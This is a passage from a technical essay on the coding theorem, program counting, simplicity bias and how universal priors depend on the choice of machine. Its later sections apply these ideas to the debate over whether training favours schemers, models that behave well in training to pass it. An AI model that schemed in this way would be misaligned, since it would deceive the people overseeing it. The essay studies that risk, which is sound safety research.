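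His paper also shows that the result depends on the definition of conditional probability. The usual definition divides the probability of the pair (x,y) by the probability of y, which here gives m(x,y)/m(y), up to a constant factor. By the ordinary coding theorem, the negative logarithm of this ratio is K(x,y) - K(y), up to a constant. For prefix-free programs, this difference equals K(x|y,K(y)) up to a constant, where K(x|y,K(y)) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given both y and the number K(y).

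The second piece can be useful because no algorithm computes K(y) from y. If x is K(y) itself, a program given K(y) needs only a constant number of bits to print it. A program given only y may need on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of y. Vitányi shows that the theorem fails for the usual ratio by an amount of this order, so one has to define m(x|y) directly by the programs that print x when given y.

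Chaitin had avoided the problem differently in 1975. In his definition, programs receive a shortest program for y instead of y itself. Running that shortest program gives y, and its length is K(y). With this definition, the conditional probability agrees with the usual ratio up to a constant factor.

### Soares's proposal to count every program

In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares objects to measuring an output's simplicity by its shortest program alone, since all its programs contribute to its probability. He proposes using -log2 m(x) instead, which he calls alt-complexity. By this measure, an output with two 17-bit programs is as simple as one with a single 16-bit program, and 256 programs of the same length count as much as one program that is eight bits shorter. The "cross-entropy" in the title is the surprise, in bits, of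 someone who assigned probabilities by random programs and then learned that x was the true output.

Soares gives an example in which the two measures disagree. Suppose the data have ruled out all programs except one four-bit program that predicts a 0 and three five-bit programs that predict a 1. The shortest program predicts a 0, but the total weights are 2/32 for 0 and 3/32 for 1, so Solomonoff's method gives the 1 a probability of 60%.

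Soares's main argument comes from physics. A program that simulates a universe has to settle some conventions, such as where to put the origin of the coordinates. In theories with gauge symmetry, it also has to choose an angle for every point of space and time. These choices make no difference to what anyone observes, but they make the program longer. He therefore argues that the shortest-program measure penalises physics for something that does not make it more complicated. If the laws and starting conditions take p bits and the choice takes g more, there are 2^g programs of p + g bits, one for each choice. Their combined weight is 2^(-p), the same as if no choice had been necessary.

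The coding theorem limits how much this can matter, because a weight of 2^(-p) implies a program of at most p + c bits, however large g is. In the simplest case, where the choices are interchangeable, that program can use a choice with a very short description, such as zero everywhere. The bits that specify the choice in the other programs are then a kind of padding.

In the comments on his post, Soares doubted that this works for gauge theories, because the choice of gauge and the description of the quantum state depend on each other. Changing one without the other gives the wrong predictions, and he didn't see how a program could pick out the matching pairs. A commenter called interstice answered that the program doesn't need to, because the procedure in the proof runs every pair and adds up the weights of those that produce the same observations. The total determines the length of the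 codeword.

Soares added the theorem to his post but kept his conclusion. Even with a constant of only 10 bits, a cluster of long programs could have 1,024 times the weight of the shortest program. Some possible universes would get nearly all their probability from one short program, but he thinks ours looks more like those that would get almost none from one, with a ratio of perhaps 512 to 1. He takes this as evidence for his measure. Another commenter on the post warned against concluding from the theorem that one explanation dominates, because the bound on the number of explanations might well exceed 10^100 for sensible programming languages.

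The theorem does allow a ratio of 512 to 1, but it is hard to see how physics could provide evidence of one, because the ratio depends on the machine as well as on the universe. On the machine U' described above, all the other programs for a finite output together have at most seven times the weight of its shortest one. On the machine that ignores its first 1,000 bits, any one shortest program contributes only a tiny fraction of an output's weight, even if the output's physics involves no arbitrary choices. To use the ratio as evidence, we would first need a reason to prefer one machine over another.

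Soares has a stronger case on the question of definition. The probability of a finite output under random programs is exactly m(x), and the length of the shortest program only approximates its logarithm. One commenter, who had learned this in a university course, pointed out that specialists have long known it. Soares first suggested that total weights would simplify many theorems in the field, but became less confident after learning that the two measures differ by at most a constant. Lang uses total weights throughout *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (2025) and reports that the results are more elegant and easier to prove.

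The choice matters more for infinite sequences, which were Solomonoff's original concern. In the discussion with Soares, interstice later pointed out that the difference between the two measures is no longer bounded by a constant for these sequences.

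## Program counts measured on small machines

Because of the halting problem, no general method can count the programs that produce a given output on a universal machine. But for very small Turing machines, one can run every machine and tally the outputs. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (Delahaye and Zenil, 2011) reports these tallies for machines with up to four states. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) extends them to five.

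### Running every machine

These counts treat each machine as a program. A machine has n states, two symbols (0 and 1), and one rule for each combination of state and symbol, so it has 2n rules. A rule either writes a symbol, moves the head left or right and enters one of the n states, or it writes a symbol and halts. This allows 4n + 2 possibilities for each rule and (4n+2)^(2n) machines. With four states there are 18^8 = 11,019,960,576 machines, and with five there are 22^10 = 26,559,922,791,424. The output is the string in the cells the head has visited when the machine halts. The tally covers each machine twice, once on a tape filled with 0s and once on a tape filled with 1s. Symmetries made many of these runs unnecessary.

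The halting problem is solved for four-state machines. The longest run that halts takes 107 steps, a figure known as a Busy Beaver number, so a machine still running after 107 steps will never halt. About 27.1% of the runs halt, and these halting runs produce 1,832 different strings, including every string of up to 8 bits.

For five states, one machine was known to halt after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had yet proved that this was the longest run. Soler-Toscano and colleagues stopped every machine after 500 steps. As a check, they let 12.3 billion randomly chosen machines run for up to 5,000 steps, and only 50 halted after step 500. They also fitted an exponential curve to the running times, which implied that the cutoff misses a fraction of about 6 · 10^(-173) of the halting machines. The 50 late machines show that this estimate is far too low. The cutoff can hardly affect the frequencies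 of common strings, but it could affect those of the rarest strings, which are about 2^(-39).

The five-state count produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits. The table gives the most frequent strings and the share of halting runs that produced each one. Strings in the same row each have the frequency shown.

| Strings | Frequency, four states | -log2 | Frequency, five states | -log2 |
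|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.205 | 2.29 | 0.175 | 2.51 |
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | 0.102 | 3.29 | 0.0996 | 3.33 |
| 000, 111 | 0.0188 | 5.74 | 0.0237 | 5.40 |
| 001, 011, 100, 110 | 0.0180 | 5.79 | 0.0229 | 5.45 |
| 010, 101 | 0.0171 | 5.87 | 0.0220 | 5.51 |
| 0000, 1111 | 0.00250 | 8.64 | 0.00410 | 7.93 |

The share of five-state machines that halt follows from the first row. A machine prints a single bit only if it halts at its first step, and 2 of the 22 possible first rules make it halt. These machines are 9.1% of all five-state machines and 35% of those that halt within 500 steps, so about 26% of all five-state machines halt within 500 steps.

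The researchers call the numbers in the -log2 columns complexity values. Their "coding theorem method" uses a string's frequency to estimate its algorithmic probability, and the negative logarithm of that frequency to estimate its complexity. The results often look sensible. In the four-state count, the values for seven-bit strings range from 18.03 for 0000000 to 21.57 for 0001011, and 0101010 comes soon after 0000000. The same strings come first and last in the five-state count.

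### Comparisons with other measures

The two counts agree well on the 1,832 strings they share. The rank correlation is 0.93, although this partly reflects length, since longer strings are generally rarer in both. The complexity values differ by at most 5.0 bits, and by at most 2.8 bits for the most frequent quarter of the strings. These differences are small compared with the full range of values, which goes up to about 30 in the four-state count, but 5 bits is more than the range for seven-bit strings.

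It is more informative to compare the number of rules that machines use. A five-state machine has ten rules but may halt before using them all. The unused rules can be anything, so they act as padding. If a machine uses only j rules, 22^(10-j) machines behave exactly like it. Each additional rule it uses divides this number by 22, which is equivalent to about 4.5 bits.

Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*, sampled 2.8 trillion five-state machines and found, for each string, the fewest rules that any of them used to print it. This number had a correlation of 0.83 with the complexity value, or 0.81 after controlling for the string's length. The mean complexity value was 2.5 for strings that needed one rule, 11.5 for those that needed five and 37.6 for those that needed ten.

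Padding guarantees part of this correlation, because a string that needs few rules must be fairly frequent. Strings that needed nine or ten rules could in principle have been just as frequent if a huge number of unrelated machines printed them, but on the whole they were not. A string printed by only one machine and its padded versions would have a complexity value of about 21 if the machine used five rules and about 44 if it used ten. The actual means are roughly 10 and 6 bits lower. Up to 4.6 bits of each gap come from machines that differ only in how they number their states, and the rest comes from other ways of printing the same strings. The gap for ten rules is probably too small, because the count leaves out all machines with more than ten rules.

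The researchers also looked at logical depth, which is roughly how long the shortest program for a string takes to run. Theory does not predict that depth should track complexity, and the correlation between the two was only -0.06 once they controlled for length. For example, one machine ran for 441 steps to print "10" twenty times followed by a "1", a string with a fairly low complexity value for its length.

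Evidence from other sources is less consistent. Delahaye and Zenil report that rankings based on Turing machine counts correlate to varying degrees with those from quite different models of computation, such as cellular automata, in which rows of cells update according to their neighbours. Compression programs aren't useful for comparison on strings this short, because they tend to give all strings of up to about 100 bits the same value. But Soler-Toscano and colleagues report that program counts and compression agree closely when used to classify images.

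### How far the tables support the theorem

The complexity values in these tables come from applying the coding theorem as if its constant were zero, so they are not independent measurements of K. The constant is unknown and could easily exceed 39 bits, the largest value in the five-state table. Delahaye and Zenil reply that the constant is common to all the values and so should not affect their order, but the theorem only limits the difference between -log2 m(x) and K(x), which can vary from string to string within that limit. Even a 10-bit limit would allow the true order of the seven-bit strings to be the reverse of the one in the table.

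The values also rise too quickly with length, by nearly three bits of complexity for each bit of length. They go from about 2.5 for one bit to around 20 for seven bits and, in the five-state count, more than 30 for typical strings of twelve bits. On a universal machine, the complexity of long strings can rise by only slightly more than one bit per bit of length on average. The values rise faster on the small machines because these have no efficient way to store a string and print it. Up to five bits, a string needs as many rules as it has bits, and specifying each rule takes about 4.5 bits. Delahaye and Zenil suggest subtracting a constant from all the values, but that would not change how quickly they rise.

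The tables therefore illustrate the coding theorem but don't test it. The count of rules comes closer to a test because it compares frequency with a separate measure of program size, but it covers only machines with ten rules.

### Maps that are not universal machines

Many processes turn inputs into outputs but cannot run arbitrary programs. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) cites the absence of universal machines and purely random programs in nature as reasons why applying algorithmic probability directly there is problematic. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) asked how much of the coding theorem still holds in such cases.

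They considered maps that have finitely many equally likely inputs and produce an output for each one. In one example, the input is a sequence of 55 RNA nucleotides and the output is the pattern of bonds that forms when the molecule folds. Let P(x) be the share of inputs that lead to x. As in Levin's proof, x gets a codeword of about -log2 P(x) bits, but here every computation finishes, so a decoder can find the exact probabilities by running the map on every input. If the map and the set of inputs have short descriptions, a frequent output must be simple.

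Since K is uncomputable, Dingle and colleagues replaced it with an estimate K'(x) based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for patterns that occur earlier in the string. They proposed the approximate bound

P(x) ≤ 2^(-a·K'(x) - b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on x. They call the tendency that it describes simplicity bias. Without any sampling, one can take b to be 0 and a to be log2(N) divided by the largest value of K', where N is the number of possible outputs. On a logarithmic scale, the bound is then a straight line that falls from a probability of 1 at zero complexity to 1/N, the average probability, at the highest complexity.

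The bound held up well for RNA folding, a system of equations that describes a biological clock, a model of financial trading and a set of rules that generate plant shapes. Half of the inputs mapped to a small share of the outputs, ranging from less than 0.1% to 3% depending on the map. These results are better evidence than the small-machine tables because the complexity estimates come from compressing the outputs rather than from how often they occur.

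A map based on a random 32-by-32 matrix was an exception. Its outputs were as unevenly distributed as those of the RNA map, but the frequent ones were not especially simple. Such a matrix takes many bits to describe, and this complexity can carry over to the map's outputs. A similar map with a simple matrix did show simplicity bias. Even for a simple map, the bound can appear to fail if many outputs are simple but hard to compress, like the digits of pi.

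Later work found the same bias in self-assembly. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) counts how many sets of assembly rules produce each structure. The highest probability at each level of complexity falls roughly exponentially as complexity increases, in two and three dimensions and for three measures of complexity. This decline is evidence of the bias, but the absence of points above the upper bound is not, because the bound is fitted to lie on or above every plotted point. The plots omit structures that arise from fewer than three sets of rules, so they cannot show how many structures are extremely rare.

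### Simple outputs that are rare

Dingle and colleagues' bound is only an upper bound. In nearly all the maps studied so far, many simple outputs have probabilities far below it. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) describes an abundance of such outputs as a signature of simplicity bias.

A simple output x cannot be rare on a universal machine, because its shortest program alone gives it a probability of at least 2^(-K(x)). A more limited map may be unable to run that program. Outside universal machines, an output's high frequency therefore shows that it is simple, provided the map is simple too. To show that a simple output is frequent, we also have to know which outputs the particular map produces easily.

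Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, compared two symmetric structures that short RNA molecules fold into. The structures had the same estimated complexity, but one was about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer structure contains several isolated bonds, which are hard to form, so only specially ordered sequences fold into it.

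They also showed that rare simple outputs must come from unusually regular inputs. Suppose the inputs have 100 bits and an output with a complexity of 20 bits has 2^50 inputs. Its probability is 2^(-50), which is 30 bits below the upper bound of 2^(-20) set by its complexity. We can specify any of its inputs by describing the output in 20 bits and giving the input's position among the 2^50 in another 50. This takes 70 bits, up to a constant, so each of these inputs is compressible by 30 bits. Only about one input in 2^30 is that compressible. In general, outputs at least d bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1-d), up to a constant factor.

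An output generated by a random input is therefore likely to be near the bound, but one picked from a list of all possible outputs may not be. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low Complexity, Low Probability Patterns and Consequences for Algorithmic Probability Applications*, measured the difference by using only the estimated complexities of two outputs to guess which was more probable. For a finite-state transducer, a very limited kind of computer, they were right 79% of the time when random inputs generated both outputs, but only 63% of the time when both were chosen uniformly from the list. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For RNA, the figures were 78% and 71%, although the second is probably too high because their sample missed many rare outputs.

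Some of their examples have straightforward causes. In economic time series, where each bit records whether a value is above or below the average, 0000000011111111 was about 1,000 times as frequent as 1111111011111111. Any steadily rising series gives the first string, while the second requires one very low value amid high ones. The transducer was biased against 1s, although swapping 0s and 1s leaves a string's complexity almost unchanged. Such biases do not explain why the pattern is so widespread, a question Alaskandarani and Dingle left open. They also noted that the pattern is not inevitable, since one can construct a map whose outputs all lie on the bound. In October 2025, *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* still stated simplicity bias only as an upper bound.

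These exceptions can occur even on a universal computer. As Alaskandarani and Dingle note, a desktop computer can run any program that fits in its memory, but if it only predicts how random RNA sequences will fold, simple structures can be as rare as in any other calculation of the same map. The lower bound on probability requires the programs themselves to be random, not only the data given to a fixed program.

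## How the result depends on the universal machine

The coding theorem holds on every universal prefix-free machine, but which outputs have short programs can depend on the machine. So can whether an output with a short program also has many longer ones. Changing the machine changes complexities by at most a constant. The size of that constant matters when an argument compares two particular outputs, and the constant does not limit how much program counts can differ between machines.

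### The invariance theorem

Suppose a universal machine U can simulate another universal machine V after reading a fixed instruction w of t bits. When U receives w followed by any program p, it prints whatever V would print on p. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then w followed by p is a program for x on U, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + t.

If V can simulate U after an instruction of t' bits, the same argument gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + t'. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the larger of t and t' for every x, a result called the invariance theorem. In Grünwald and Vitányi's version, U runs LISP, V runs Java, and w is a compiler written in LISP that translates Java programs.

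A similar rule holds for probabilities. Every program for x on V becomes a program for x on U that is t bits longer, so m_U(x) is at least 2^(-t) · m_V(x).

When two outputs are compared, the two translation constants add up. Suppose x is 20 bits simpler than y on V. Moving to U can add up to t bits to the complexity of x and remove up to t' bits from that of y, so x is still simpler than y on U if t + t' is less than 20. A Java compiler written in LISP would take many thousands of bits, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that x and y keep their order between ordinary programming languages. Such languages may agree much more closely in practice, but that would depend on the particular languages and outputs and would not follow from the theorem.

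### Machines built to favour an output

For any output, however complex, some universal machine prints it from a one-bit program. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string s of a million coin flips and an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, on which s almost certainly has no short program. He then defines a machine U_bad that prints s if the first bit of its program is 0, and runs U_nice on the remaining bits if the first bit is 1. U_bad is universal because it can run any U_nice program with a 1 added to the front. The probability of s is about 2^(-1,000,000) on U_nice and more than 1/2 on U_bad. Simulating U_bad on U_nice takes about a million bits because the instruction must contain s.

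The coding theorem holds on both machines. On U_bad, s has a one-bit program, so it is both probable and simple.

A much smaller change can reverse a lead of 20 bits. Suppose again that the shortest programs for x and y on U have 100 and 120 bits, and let r be the first 22 bits of the shortest program for y. We define a machine V that reads the first bit of its program and then runs U on the rest. If the first bit is 0, V runs U as though U had already read r. The shortest program for y on V has 99 bits, the 0 and the last 98 bits of the old program. The shortest program for x has 101 bits, unless x also has a program on U that begins with r and is shorter than 122 bits. Without such a program, y is simpler than x by two bits on V. Simulating V on U takes only the 22 bits of r and a fixed instruction for using them.

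A machine can also remove the differences among a large set of outputs. Consider a machine that handles two kinds of program:

- a 0 followed by any million bits prints those million bits;
- a 1 followed by a fixed string of two million bits, and then a program for U, runs that program on U.

This machine is universal, although simulating U takes 2,000,001 extra bits. On it, every million-bit string has complexity exactly 1,000,001, including a million zeros and the first million binary digits of pi. All these strings have almost the same probability. The overhead for simulating U is constant, as the invariance theorem requires, but it is larger than any difference between the strings' complexities on U.

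Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, distinguishes two ways of reading the theorem. For any two fixed machines, the complexity per bit of a sequence converges to the same value on both as the sequence gets longer. But we can also choose two machines that make the complexities of a fixed sequence differ by as much as we like. Grünwald and Vitányi likewise call the theory inherently asymptotic and warn that a statement such as K(a) = b means little on its own.

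A machine can favour only a limited number of outputs, because at most 2^k outputs can have a complexity of k bits or less. For example, no machine gives more than about a million outputs a complexity of 20 bits or less. A machine's designer can choose which outputs have low complexity, but most strings of a million bits have a complexity of nearly a million bits or more on every machine.

### When more data does not correct the machine

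A bad choice of machine does limited damage to prediction. If Solomonoff's method predicts the bits of a computable sequence, the number of errors is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine therefore changes this bound by a constant, and a predictor with enough data will recover from a poor start.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of universal machine can determine how an agent behaves. Its example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights all computable environments by a universal prior and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as the policy's expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above a small number ε.

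The construction gives most of the probability to an environment that behaves like the original mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. With ε = 0.01, this environment has about 99% of the probability, so any deviation has an expected reward below 0.01. While the agent follows the policy, this environment makes the same predictions as the original mixture, so no observation can reduce its probability. The agent never deviates, so it never learns that deviating would not end its rewards.

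The choice of universal machine also matters whenever the data cannot settle a comparison between two programs. If both programs fit all the data, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the prior. Schemers, by definition, behave well in training, so training data that fit a well-behaved model may fit a schemer equally well. If the universal machine unduly favours one of them, more data of the same sort would not correct this.

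### A machine without extra programs for simple outputs

So far, changing the machine has only changed which outputs are simple. One can also keep every complexity the same and remove the padding. The following derivation starts from any universal prefix-free machine U and constructs a machine W that accepts only some of U's programs:

1. Run all of U's programs in parallel.
2. Whenever a program halts with output x, accept it if it is shorter than every program already accepted for x, or if there are none. Otherwise, discard it.

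Given a tape, W first runs U on it. If U halts after reading a program p, W repeats the procedure above until it reaches p. If the procedure accepts p, W prints the output. Otherwise, W runs forever. W's valid programs are a subset of U's, so none is the beginning of another.

Which programs the procedure accepts can depend on the order in which they halt. On the toy machine from the first section, programs 0 and 110 both print 11. If 110 halts first, the procedure accepts it and later accepts the shorter program 0 as well. If 0 halts first, the procedure discards 110.

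Every string x has the same complexity on W as on U. The first of the shortest programs for x to halt is shorter than any program accepted for x before it, so the procedure accepts it. Once the procedure has accepted a program of a given length for x, it never accepts another of that length, so N_n(x) on W is 0 or 1 for every string x and length n.

In the example with complexities of 100 and 120 bits, padding alone gave x about a million times as many 1,000-bit programs as y. On W, x and y each have at most one program of that length, so a random choice among W's valid 1,000-bit programs doesn't favor simple outputs over complex ones. A simple output may have no 1,000-bit program while a complex one does.

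Length-weighted probability still favours simple outputs on W. The shortest program for x contributes 2^(-K(x)), and the others have different, greater lengths, so

2^(-K(x)) ≤ m_W(x) < 2^(-K(x)) + 2^(-K(x)-1) + 2^(-K(x)-2) + ... = 2 · 2^(-K(x)).

The coding theorem therefore holds on W with an error of less than one bit. In the example, x has between 2^19 and 2^21 times the weight of y.

An output with many programs has a short program on every universal machine, because the proof only needs to list the outputs with many programs. The converse depends on the machine, because a short program guarantees many longer ones for the same output only if the machine allows padding.

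W is universal only in a weak sense. No fixed instruction can make it simulate a machine that has two programs of the same length for one output, because putting the instruction before each program would give W two programs of the same length for that output, which W cannot have. However, an algorithm can convert any program p for U into a program for W with the same output and no greater length. It runs the parallel procedure until p halts, by which time the procedure has accepted either p or another program for the same output that is at most as long as p. This is enough for the invariance theorem, which does not involve the number of programs.

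The result also depends on whether we count all tapes or only the programs that use every bit. If we count all tapes, the unread bits act as padding, and the share of tapes that print x approaches m_W(x), as it does on any prefix-free machine. W therefore doesn't affect an argument that starts from fair coin flips on a tape, as Hubinger's does, but counting complete programs of a given length requires a machine with padding.

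A machine can go further and give each string only a single program, but then its complexities cannot all stay within a constant of those on U. On such a machine, we could compute the complexity of any string by running all programs until one printed it, since that would be the string's only program. If these complexities were within a constant of those on U, the proof from the first section that no algorithm computes K would give a contradiction. W avoids this problem because a shorter program for the same string may always turn up later.

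### Programming systems with one program per function

Richard Friedberg proved in 1958 that a programming system for functions that take inputs can be complete without duplicates. In such a system, called a Friedberg numbering, each program is a number. Every computable function, including those undefined on some inputs, has exactly one number, and a single machine can compute any of the functions from its number.

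Friedberg's construction does this without having to decide whether two programs compute the same function, which no algorithm can do in general. Roughly, it copies a program from an ordinary list for as long as that program seems to be the first on the list for its function. If the program begins to look like a duplicate of an earlier one, the construction abandons the copy and completes it as a function that no other number stands for. If the two programs later turn out to differ, it may have to start a new copy.

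In a Friedberg numbering, each function has exactly one program, so counting programs is the same as counting functions. The 2^n programs of n bits compute 2^n different functions. This matters for Hubinger's reply to the memorisation argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, because in a language with padding, a function that fits a simple pattern has many more programs than one that memorises.

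A programming system is called acceptable if an algorithm can translate any program from any other system into an equivalent program in this one. Ordinary programming languages are acceptable, but no Friedberg numbering is. If we could translate Python programs into a Friedberg numbering, we could check whether two Python programs compute the same function by translating both and comparing the numbers, which would solve the halting problem. In every acceptable system, an algorithm can produce infinitely many programs equivalent to any given one, a property called padding. Sterkenburg's main theorem about universal priors also requires an acceptable enumeration, though of probability distributions rather than functions.

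But acceptability doesn't determine how many equivalent programs have a given length, and an acceptable system might have few that are close in length to the original. The exponential counts come from a stronger property: the machine can simulate any other machine after reading a fixed instruction for that machine. A program can then be padded by any number of bits with an overhead of at most a constant plus the bits that mark where the padding ends, which acceptability alone doesn't guarantee.

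### The search for a natural machine

If one universal machine were the natural choice, most of this dependence would disappear. Machines like U_bad look contrived, and Müller tried to formalize this impression using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. For example, U_nice needs about a million bits to simulate U_bad, while U_bad can simulate U_nice after reading a single 1.

He considered a random walk over all universal machines. Once a machine has read a bit, its behaviour on the rest of the input defines another machine, and for at least one of the two possible bits, that machine is also universal. The walk moves to it, choosing by a fair coin flip if both bits lead to universal machines. From U_bad it always moves to U_nice, but would rarely return. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would be a natural weight for that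 machine. One could then use these weights to average a string's probability over all machines.

Müller proved that no such weights exist. He constructed a sequence of universal machines M_1, M_2, ... in which M_i reads i bits. If all the bits are 0, M_i turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise, it turns into M_(i+1). The chance of leaving the sequence is 1/2 at M_1 and halves with each later machine. A walk that starts at M_1 therefore has a probability of about 29% of never leaving the sequence and never visiting the same machine twice.

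The walk does settle down on some smaller sets of machines, such as those in which every machine switches to a fixed universal machine whenever a certain string appears in its input, but someone has to choose the string and the universal machine.

Müller thinks a deeper obstacle is that outputs can be renamed. When a string describes something else, such as the positions of particles in a gas, the description can be encoded in many ways, and an algorithm can translate between them. If a set of machines contains every renamed version of each of its members, each string must have the same probability as infinitely many others, which is possible only if that probability is zero. If a set does yield natural weights, renaming its machines' outputs produces another set that also yields natural weights but gives the strings different probabilities. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence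 on the machine must fail.

This conclusion goes somewhat beyond his theorems, because a criterion could treat some renamings as more natural than others. However, the obvious way to rank renamings is by complexity, and measuring complexity already requires choosing a machine. Müller stopped looking for a privileged machine, at least in a later paper, *Law without law* (2017), which fixes an arbitrary universal machine and defines everything relative to it.

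Leike and Hutter discuss a more modest proposal to accept only machines that short programs can translate to and from some reference machine. This would exclude U_bad if the reference machine were U_nice. They point out that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The test may not even exclude their own bad priors. With ε = 0.01, the machine that makes AIXI follow a fixed policy can simulate the reference machine after 7 bits. For the reference machine to simulate that machine, it needs a description of the policy and of ε, plus some fixed parts. A policy of doing nothing takes very few bits to describe, so the machine that enforces it might well pass the test.

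Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the success of Solomonoff's method at all. One of his reasons is a theorem about machines that print their output bit by bit without necessarily stopping. Feeding fair coin flips to all universal machines of this kind gives a collection of priors. Feeding them flips of a biased coin gives the same collection, apart from a technical condition on the machines, and so does averaging over all the allowed probability distributions with any computable set of positive weights. Choosing a machine is therefore equivalent to choosing weights. Giving every allowed distribution some positive weight guarantees good predictions in the long run, and he finds it unclear what a preference for short programs adds to this.

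The theorem also bears on Hubinger's claim that the universal prior rests on indifference between 0 and 1 at each new bit. A prior that comes from a fair coin on one machine also comes, on another machine, from a coin that lands heads two times out of three. Unless something else fixes the machine, assuming a fair coin doesn't narrow down the priors.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two defences of the method conflict. The first is that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run. The second, the usual answer to the complaint that the method is uncomputable, is to use computable approximations, but no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the original. A trained network has also seen only a finite amount of data, and the theorems about the long run don't specify how much is enough for the choice of machine to stop mattering.

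### Choosing the machine to fit machine learning

Hubinger would choose a universal machine whose prior generalises well, as machine learning does. He considers such a prior a reasonable first approximation of training, but does not claim that training follows it exactly.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Quintin Pope object to this kind of reasoning. They accept short description length as one reasonable meaning of "simple". But they argue that a short description implies a high probability only if the language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses. In that case, "simple" just means "likely", and our intuitions about simplicity can't tell us whether training will produce schemers. They would rather study the biases of training directly, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change.

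The coding theorem supports this objection if the machine fits training perfectly. Let P(x) be the probability that training produces x, and suppose P is computable. By the Kraft inequality, there is a set of codewords in which x has about -log2 P(x) bits. We can build a machine that decodes one of these codewords if its program starts with a 0, and runs an ordinary universal machine if the program starts with a 1 followed by a fixed string of e bits. This machine is universal. Every output x with a probability of at least 2^(-e) has a complexity of -log2 P(x), rounded up, plus one bit, so calling x simple on this machine means only that training is likely to produce it.

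The construction works for any computable P, even that of a learner that chooses uniformly among all strings of a million bits. The resulting machine would be much like the one described earlier, on which all these strings are equally simple. The existence of a universal machine that fits neural networks therefore isn't evidence that networks favour simplicity. Hubinger also argued in the comments on the essay that, for anyone who believes in Occam's razor, a learning algorithm generalises exactly to the extent that it approximates a simplicity prior. But if we choose the machine so that the algorithm approximates a simplicity prior, good generalisation can't also count as evidence that it does.

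His proposal has more content if we choose the machine using some results and then use it to predict others, as scientists do with any fitted model, because those predictions could be wrong. The studies of simplicity bias in RNA folding and similar maps avoided the circularity by instead measuring complexity with a compression method that did not depend on how frequent the outputs were.

Even so, the results used to choose the machine may not settle the case of schemers. Suppose a machine V fits everything we have observed about training, and two outputs we have not observed, x and y, have complexities of 100 and 120 bits on V. A second machine, V', prints y when its program is a string of 99 zeros, and runs V on the rest of the program when the first bit is 1. Every output other than y has exactly half the weight it had on V, so their relative weights are unchanged. But the complexity of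 y is now 99 bits and that of x is 101. We therefore cannot choose between the machines by observing the relative frequencies of outputs other than y.

We would naturally reject V' because it contains a special exception for y, but this objection is stronger when the lead being reversed is larger. By the invariance theorem, a machine can reverse a lead of d bits only if the programs that translate between the two machines, one in each direction, total at least d bits. An exception that reverses a million-bit lead is therefore conspicuous on any reference machine that doesn't already have the same bias. The exception that reversed a 20-bit lead earlier took only 22 bits and a fixed instruction, much less than a translator between two ordinary programming languages takes.

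Memorisation is an example of a large difference. Belrose and Pope offer a parody in which simplicity favours overfitting, because an overfitted network can compute something very simple, such as a constant, outside its training set. Carlsmith objected in the comments that fitting the training data and then switching to a very different function doesn't seem simple. A rough calculation is possible for one of the essay's own examples, a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A program that adds correctly on those problems and prints a constant on all others must in effect specify which problems they are. If they were chosen at random, this takes about 17,900 bits. A program that adds correctly everywhere doesn't need this information. If addition takes less than 1,000 bits, the overfitted function is more complex by about 17,000 bits, so the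 parody would succeed only on a machine very different from ordinary ones.

In this case, "simple" means more than "likely", because any two machines that translate into each other for a total of less than 17,000 bits give the same answer, and we can work out that answer without looking at the results of training. Hubinger's approach works here, and it would work equally well for schemers if they differed from other models by thousands of bits. If the difference is only a few dozen bits, Belrose and Pope's objection applies, since two equally reasonable machines could give opposite answers.

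## When the output is a whole behaviour, or running time is limited

The coding theorem applies to programs that print a finite string and halt, however long they take. But an AI system's behaviour is a function that assigns a response to every input, and a trained network does only a limited amount of computation for each response. Both differences weaken the theorem, mostly in one direction.

### Finitely many inputs

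If there are finitely many possible inputs, a behaviour is a finite table that lists the response to each one. A language model that always gives the same response to the same input has such a table. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its input can hold up to 1,000 of them, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 inputs of full length. Nobody could write out the table, but the theorem only requires it to be finite.

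Suppose the machine reads the program from one tape and the input from another, and fair coin flips supply the program. Let f be a table that lists a response to every possible input, and let m(f) be the probability that the machine gives all the responses in f. An algorithm can approximate m(f) from below by running all programs on all inputs in parallel. When a program has responded to every input, the algorithm adds that program's probability to the total for the table it produced. Each sequence of coin flips produces at most one table, so the totals sum to at most 1. Levin's proof uses only these two properties, that the totals can be approximated from below and that they sum to at most 1, so it also shows that the shortest program for f has -log2 m(f) bits, up to a constant. The constant includes the length of a description of the list of inputs, which can be as short as "all sequences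 of 1,000 tokens".

Padding works for behaviours as it does for strings. With finitely many inputs, a simple behaviour therefore has many programs, and the converse also holds.

### Unlimited inputs

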